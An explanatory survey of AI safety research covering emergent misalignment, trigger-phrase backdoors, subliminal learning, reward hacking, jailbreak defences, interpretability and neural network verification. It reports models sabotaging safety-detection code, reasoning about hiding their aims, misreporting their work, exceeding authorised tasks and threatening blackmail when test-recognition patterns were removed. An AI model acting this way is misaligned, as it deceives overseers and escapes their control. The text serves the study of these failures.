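Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on subjects that the training did not cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

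The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. A second language model rated each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. Reasonably coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues chose these questions partly because they brought out the effect. On a broader set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

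In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore didn't cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so testers who did not know the phrase would probably have passed it.

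Later results differ widely:

| Study | Models | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% on selected questions |
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* | Open models, from 0.5 billion parameters | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice | Up to 40% |
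| Dickson (2025), *The Devil in the Details* | Nine open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | Insecure code | 0.68%, compared with 0.07% before |

Dickson's result confirms that the effect exists but comes close to failing to replicate its size. He also found that the rate of misaligned answers was 0.96% when the model had to use JSON, a structured data format, and 0.42% when it used ordinary language. A format that resembles code may therefore bring out behaviour learned from code. Turner and colleagues' models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, so it's hard to attribute all the misaligned answers to damage to the model.

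Researchers have proposed two main explanations, which are compatible. The first is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character. On this view, fine-tuning on harmful answers makes the model more likely to write as a malicious or careless character. This explanation fits the computer security control, since a teacher who provides flawed code on request isn't malicious. Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for it inside their models. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the misalignment.

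Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, emphasise gradient descent instead. They trained a model to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally, but only by penalising changes to its behaviour on other subjects. The broadly misaligned solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes to the weights. On this account, "give harmful answers" is easier to learn than "give harmful answers about medicine", even though the data fit both. Neither explanation yet lets a developer calculate how far the effects of new training data will spread.

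### Traits passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe training data in which a careful reader could not see anything wrong, unlike the data that produced emergent misalignment. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed outputs containing anything other than numbers in the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

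The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, compared with at most about 1% for control models.

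The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably don't carry a hidden message that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for networks that start from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. Its outputs on some input then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate α, changes the student's weights by

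α · Jᵀ J Δ

The overlap between this change and Δ is α · ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so imitating the teacher's outputs on any input never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a student network that saw only images of random noise and copied only outputs that did not stand for any digit. The student still learned to read more than half of the real handwritten digits in the test.

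The proof covers a single small step in which the student sees the teacher's exact outputs. The student model in the owl experiment took many steps and saw only the numbers the teacher had written, so there is still some dispute about how the trait was passed on. *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (Zur et al., 2025) suggests that raising the probability of some numbers also raises the probability of "owl", and vice versa.

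In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that this was not necessary. They traced most of the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Excluding those tokens from the training loss removed most of the effect. Even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it, so subliminal learning may be less of a danger in practice than the original experiments suggest. Developers who train a model on the output of a closely related model should still test the new model itself, since reading the data may not be enough.

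### What a model learns from reward hacking

Emergent misalignment is also a reason to care about reward hacking that does little harm in itself. Betley and colleagues put their harmful examples in the training data, but a model can also produce such examples during reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

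Researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways of cheating on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. One method ended a test program early so that it reported success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these methods. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of misalignment, although none of the tasks rewarded the behaviour that those tests measured.

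In one test, the model worked on software for AI safety research, including code for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage this code in 12% of runs. When asked what its goals were, it reasoned in 50% of its responses about how to hide its real aims and appear safe. Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent, which tests limited to conversation would have missed.

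When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated in over 99% of cases, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' computer security control. The model seems to generalise from what the behaviour means in context as well as from the behaviour itself.

The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this result, because MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks with known weaknesses and made sure the model had information on how to exploit them. A developer who uses their instructions, which permit cheating in training, still gets a model that cheats at those tasks.

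### Adversarial examples

An attacker looks for inputs on which a system fails. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple way to make them. Backpropagation can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel as well as with each weight. The attacker then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

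x′ = x + ε · sign(slope of the loss at x)

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit in the digit reader has 784 incoming weights, each with a size of 0.1, and every pixel can change by 0.05. If every change pushes the unit's total in the same direction, the total changes by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14. Changes chosen to push the same way therefore have 28 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. A network can pass many tests with random noise and still fail on an input changed in this way.

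In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) changed images slightly so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the results. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The small changes must have contained patterns that are useful for recognising real objects, even though people don't notice them. If so, adversarial examples are partly a case of underspecification, because the labels don't restrict the network to patterns that people can see.

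The best-established defence against inputs altered to fool a network is adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs during training and teach the network the right answers. It helps but has not solved the problem, even for small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Its accuracy was about 94% on unaltered images and about 74% under a standard attack.

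Attackers can write prompts that make a language model ignore its restrictions (jailbreaks), or hide instructions in a document that the model will read (prompt injection). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of these defences, because their designers had tried fixed sets of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

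Defences can still make attacks much harder. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But participants in a public challenge got past all its levels within a week. New models also don't always resist jailbreaks better than old ones. OpenAI saw resistance get worse in two models it released in November 2026, and had to adjust which high-risk requests they refused.

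### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers run a system on 3,000 independent inputs and find no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a system fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. With a higher failure rate, the chance is even smaller. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

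| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so a pass does little to distinguish it from a system that never fails. If the testers see a single failure, the bound rises to about 1 in 630.

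The trials also have to be independent. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if failures depend on the question, the testers have sampled only 100 cases, and the bound is about 3%. Testing several versions also weakens the result. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and releases one that passes with no failures. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

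Above all, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Imagine that 1% of real uses are of a kind that the testers left out, and that the system fails in half of them. This alone causes 5,000 failures in a million uses, five times the number that the clean test seemed to allow. More trials of the original kind would not help. For deliberate attacks, the calculation gives no protection at all, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. (A proof that covers every input in a stated region avoids sampling, but only within that region.)

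Testers can learn more from each trial if they measure how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if the model never gave one. They then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

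### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

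OpenAI had chosen the objectives and the training data but still had to discover this behaviour in the finished model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other ways. It was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles.

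A plausible explanation is that training for persistence also strengthened a tendency to continue without permission, because in many tasks an agent that works around an obstacle gets further than one that stops to ask. OpenAI had not yet identified the cause when it shelved the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

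GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the new model's safety report, in which OpenAI says that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

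At least one form of inaccurate reporting had therefore become more common since GPT-6 Astra, despite the extra work. The comparison doesn't show how much OpenAI had fixed, because it leaves out the shelved GPT-6.1. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Its test results may therefore be a poorer guide to how it behaves in use.

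## Finding out how the learned system works

Testing can reveal that a network fails on a new kind of input, but people who know how the network works can predict failures they have not yet seen. In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a military vehicle, using a few minutes of camera images and his own steering. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the network seemed to drive well until the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel and avoided a crash.

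### What the driving network steered by

The ALVINN network took in a 960-pixel image and had four hidden units and 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Waibel counts 3,994 weights, including the biases, in the lecture *ALVINN*.

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, explains this kind of failure. He trained each network on less than two miles of road. On one highway, grass always bordered the left side and appeared as a dark triangle in the top left corner of the image. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so the network came to rely on its size to judge how sharply to steer right, and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. On a bridge, a barrier replaced the grass. In a test on 180 images, the average steering error more than doubled on the 32 that showed a guardrail.

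Scientific American says that Pomerleau found the cause by testing the network's responses to many images. His thesis relies instead on pictures of each hidden unit's incoming weights, drawn as a grid in the shape of the camera image. In these pictures, the weights from the upper corners stood out as large.

He then tested this explanation by changing the training. Adding random noise to every pixel made the steering worse, because it hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. Next he added or removed patches, mostly near the upper corners, in three of every four presentations of an image. This made the corners an unreliable guide, and the network's error on guardrail images was no longer significantly different from its error on the whole test set.

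### Why reading the weights is not enough

Pomerleau's pictures were readable because each incoming weight corresponded to a place in the image and the network had only four hidden units. But one unit in another of his networks responded to roads both slightly left and slightly right of centre, and supported a slight turn either way, so you could not tell where the road was from that unit's activity alone.

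To find out what such units contributed, he moved the road to different positions and angles in the input, recorded each unit's output, and multiplied it by the unit's weight to the correct steering direction. An output of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5, for example, give a contribution of +0.4, so a unit with negative output can still support the right answer. In one network, two of the four units turned on the correct output. The other two suppressed wrong directions, although they seemed to work against the correct one. Nobody could have identified this role from the images that made the units respond.

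Larger networks can mix features more thoroughly. Suppose two units have to represent three features, A, B and C, that rarely occur together:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A unit in the next layer can detect B by adding −0.5 times the first value to 0.87 times the second. This gives about 1 when B is present and −0.5 when A or C is, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. Unit 1 therefore helps represent all three features, and B is spread over both units. Researchers call this superposition. It works less well when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the detector for each gives 0.5 instead of about 1.

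*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as packing concepts into shared dimensions. Someone who has read every weight still has to find out which combinations of units represent a concept and how the rest of the network uses those combinations.

### Methods and their typical errors

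**Probing** tests whether a network's internal activity contains a given piece of information. Researchers record the activity for many inputs and train a small model, the probe, to predict a property of the input from it. For the digit reader, they could train a probe to predict from the activity of the 30 hidden units whether a digit has a closed loop. Success would show that the information is there, but the network might not use it. The probe also needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties that somebody has thought of.

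**Switching parts off** tests whether the network needs them. Thompson did this to his evolved circuit by fixing the outputs of individual cells. A part may do something even if removing it changes nothing, though people often conclude otherwise. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models in which several independent groups of components do exactly the same thing, and have seen other components take over the work of a part they had turned off. Switching a part off can also make it seem more important than it is, because an artificial value such as zero may disrupt later layers that never received it in training.

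**Patching** copies activity from one run of a model into another. A researcher might record a language model's activity on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert part of it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the inserted activity carried information that can determine the answer. Baherwani and colleagues used patching to connect abilities that appear suddenly with attention patterns. But a successful patch does not prove that a fact is stored in only one place. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, even when there is strong evidence that another part stores the concept.

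**Sparse features** are an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activity *h* from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. In a simple version, training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ (never negative) is how strongly that direction is present, and λ sets the penalty for using many directions. In the example above, a successful run would find the directions for A, B and C. People then name each feature after the inputs that activate it most, and the name may not fit inputs that activate it less. Neel Nanda, who heads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, points out that the method optimizes for sparsity, so researchers need a further filter to find the features that matter.

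**Circuit tracing** links features into a diagram of causes and effects. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced part of the model's computation with sparse features and calculated how strongly each feature affected later ones on a particular prompt. They then removed the weaker links to make the diagram readable, and checked it by changing features in the original model. The main risk is that the replacement reaches the same answer as the original model through different computations.

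Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their diagrams also took attention patterns as given, so they didn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to explain these patterns through interactions between features. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended circuit tracing.

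### Modular addition

The best-known solved case is a small network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112, and worked out how the trained network did it.

The network had learned to represent numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the network holds its sine and cosine. It combines the angles x and y of the two numbers using the identity

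cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and a similar one for the sine. This amounts to rotating by one angle and then by the other. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with one term for each frequency. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The two scores add up to about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies, including these two. When Nanda and colleagues removed all five, the network's performance collapsed, but removing the other frequencies did no harm.

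Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that changing settings such as the network's width or the strength of its attention could produce a different algorithm. They called the rotating algorithm Clock and the new one Pizza. Pizza averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, as do 1 and 2. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 1.5. Every other pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. This method can't tell sums apart when the numbers in each pair are opposite each other. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are both at the centre, although the sums differ, so the network has to combine several frequencies here too.

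An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers. But a correct explanation can reveal failures that tests would miss. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) analysed a small transformer that did ordinary addition, predicted from the transformer's method that it would fail in a rare case, and confirmed this by experiment. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) gives the example of 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the last digits must pass through every other column. With random digits, this happens in about 4.5 out of 100,000 sums, so a test of 3,000 random sums would have an 87% chance of including no such case.

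Researchers then looked for similar methods in language models not trained specifically for arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm. The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same internal module for both "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?".

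### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced what Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, combining features for "about 36" and "about 60" into one for a total in the low nineties. The other works out the last digit precisely, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 and supports answers ending in 5, and together the two paths give 95.

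When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The diagram showed no carrying. The explanation probably differs from the method because the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but learned to add by whatever method lowered the loss. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this with well-documented cases in which people invent explanations of their own mental processes.

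The two-path method is probably related to the helix. Finding the last digit of a sum is modular addition on a ten-hour clock, and the straight part of a helix can represent rough size. But the two studies examined different models with different methods, so the connection is only plausible. The model's own account of its method did not match what it actually did, so developers cannot rely on asking a model how it reached an answer, even when the answer is right and there is no reason to expect deception.

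### Reading unspoken words in 2026

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to read some of a model's intermediate results as words. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The method, called the Jacobian lens, asks which words a small change to this list would make the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

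J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the word's use in one context. Multiplying a model's current activity by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the patterns that the lens picks out.

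Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests of whether the model uses these patterns or whether they merely reflect work done elsewhere. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French":

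| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |

The model therefore also has information about the language outside the J-space, and uses it for routine writing. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

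The lens may also help with models that behave differently in tests. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers turned off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, although turning off the patterns could also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning.

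Nanda reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, which is valuable because Anthropic had studied its own model. He also considered a simpler explanation for some of the swaps. When a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", its patterns for "France" and "Paris" might overlap, so that changing one partly changes the other. The swap could then work even if the model doesn't work out "France" before "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate word worked much better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But on some prompts in Nanda's replication, both swaps worked about equally well.

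He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false alarms. Its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens shows which intermediate results a model holds, but reveals little about how the model calculates them. A researcher who saw "95" in the lens would still need something like circuit tracing to find the two paths that led to it.

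### Does every network have a short explanation?

Wolfram doubts that better tools will produce a general account of what trained networks do. He supports this with experiments on grids of very simple rules. In one, each place in the grid used one of two rules, and a hill climber searched for an arrangement whose pattern died out after exactly 50 steps. A person can solve this by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the search usually found complicated arrangements that differed from run to run and had no mechanism he could identify.

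His explanation is computational irreducibility, meaning that some computations have no shortcut. He argues that because such computations are common, a search can easily find one that happens to do what is needed. But he expects "limited pockets" in which a shorter description exists.

Modular addition and the symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained both show that training can find a method people can state in a few lines. Both tasks have a simple mathematical structure that a network can use, whereas lasting exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary target. Researchers also tend to choose tasks they expect to be able to explain. Language models are a better test because nobody designed them to be easy to study. The shared module in Llama suggests that training on many related tasks can favour mechanisms that work for all of them, which would make short explanations more common than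 Wolfram expects.

The evidence from circuit tracing fits either view. If researchers gain satisfying insight from a quarter of prompts, the other three quarters may need better tools or may have no short explanation, and researchers can't tell which from the failures alone. An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Pomerleau corrected his network once he knew it depended on the grass, although some of the weights in his pictures still puzzled him.

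People who need a short explanation can restrict the form of the solution from the start. Scientific American describes Eureqa, a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson that evolves formulas from building blocks such as addition and sine. It recovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums, and its results usually have about a dozen parameters. This approach suits problems that people can already describe with a few measured quantities, but it is much less suited to extracting those quantities from raw data such as camera images, as Pomerleau's network had to do.

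## Proving limits on behaviour

Neither testing a network nor studying how it works can establish that it never fails. Formal verification can do this for a stated set of inputs X and a stated condition ψ. If f is the network, a proof establishes that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers (programs that look for such proofs) usually search for a counterexample, an input in X that breaks the condition. If the verifier rules out every counterexample, the condition holds. Some verifiers may also stop without a result and return "unknown". A proof applies to every input in X, however many there are, but not to inputs outside X.

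### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1, and x₂ between 0 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.1 |
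| Output | 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 1.1 − 2 × 0 = 1.1 |

This bound is valid, because no allowed input gives an output outside it. But the true range is only 0.9 to 1.0, because the output is x₁ + x₂ when that sum is at most 1 and 2 − x₁ − x₂ when it is more than 1. Interval arithmetic reaches 0.7 by combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. No single input gives both, because the smallest h₁ requires a sum of 0.9 and the largest h₂ requires a sum of 1.1.

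Whether a loose bound matters depends on the condition to be proved. Interval arithmetic proves at once that the output stays below 1.2. The output does not always stay below 0.95, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give an output of 1. It is always at least 0.85, but the lower bound of 0.7 is too loose to prove this.

A verifier can tighten the bound by cutting the input region into smaller boxes and treating each one separately. Here each step halves the range of both inputs:

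| Boxes | Guaranteed output range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| 16 | 0.85 to 1.05 |
| 64 | 0.875 to 1.025 |

Sixteen boxes are enough to prove the third claim, but with more inputs there are soon too many boxes to check. Halving the range of each of the digit reader's 784 pixels just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

The verifier can also split on the state of the hidden units. In the example, h₁ is always positive, so only h₂ is undecided. That leaves two cases, each with a simple formula, and together they give the exact range. But *n* undecided units can require 2ⁿ cases.

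A third method avoids some of the splitting by keeping track of how quantities depend on the inputs. Write s for x₁ + x₂. Between s = 0.9 and s = 1.1, h₂ always lies between two straight lines:

0.5(s − 1) ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5(s − 0.9)

Since h₁ = s, the output is at least s − (s − 0.9) = 0.9 and at most s − (s − 1) = 1. The s terms cancel, and the bounds are exact without splitting. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 or 1 would give an upper bound of 1.1. Some verifiers therefore use gradients to search for good slopes, much as training does for weights.

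Bounds for larger networks are seldom so tight, and they get looser as layers are added. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried replacing part of the line method with interval arithmetic to save memory. On a digit-reading network with two layers, the bounds changed by less than a ten-millionth. With four layers they changed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792, which left them valid but hardly useful.

### Why some proofs take so long

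*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

To see the connection, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

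1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and a single ReLU unit can calculate it. A network can add up these values for all the clauses, with extra units to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Its output reaches the number of clauses only if some input satisfies all of them. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

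The result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues showed this with 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units and scored five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". Checking every combination of unit states would have meant 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Their program treated a unit's two states as separate cases only when it had to, and doing so for about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

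| Condition | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| With an intruder directly ahead in certain situations, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
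| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. Around one input, proving that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice took 6 seconds, and proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. These proofs covered the networks' advice but did not establish whether aircraft that followed it would avoid collisions.

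### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine exercise in an annual competition, which allows 116 seconds for each condition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

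The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets conditions like those above |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to a picture leave the label unchanged |
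| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole picture leave the label unchanged |

The organisers set these problems, and the winner's 94% is not its success rate on each row. Nearly a third of all the problems involved the tiny sentence classifiers. Parameter counts can also mislead, because a network with millions of parameters may be easy to verify if only one pixel can change.

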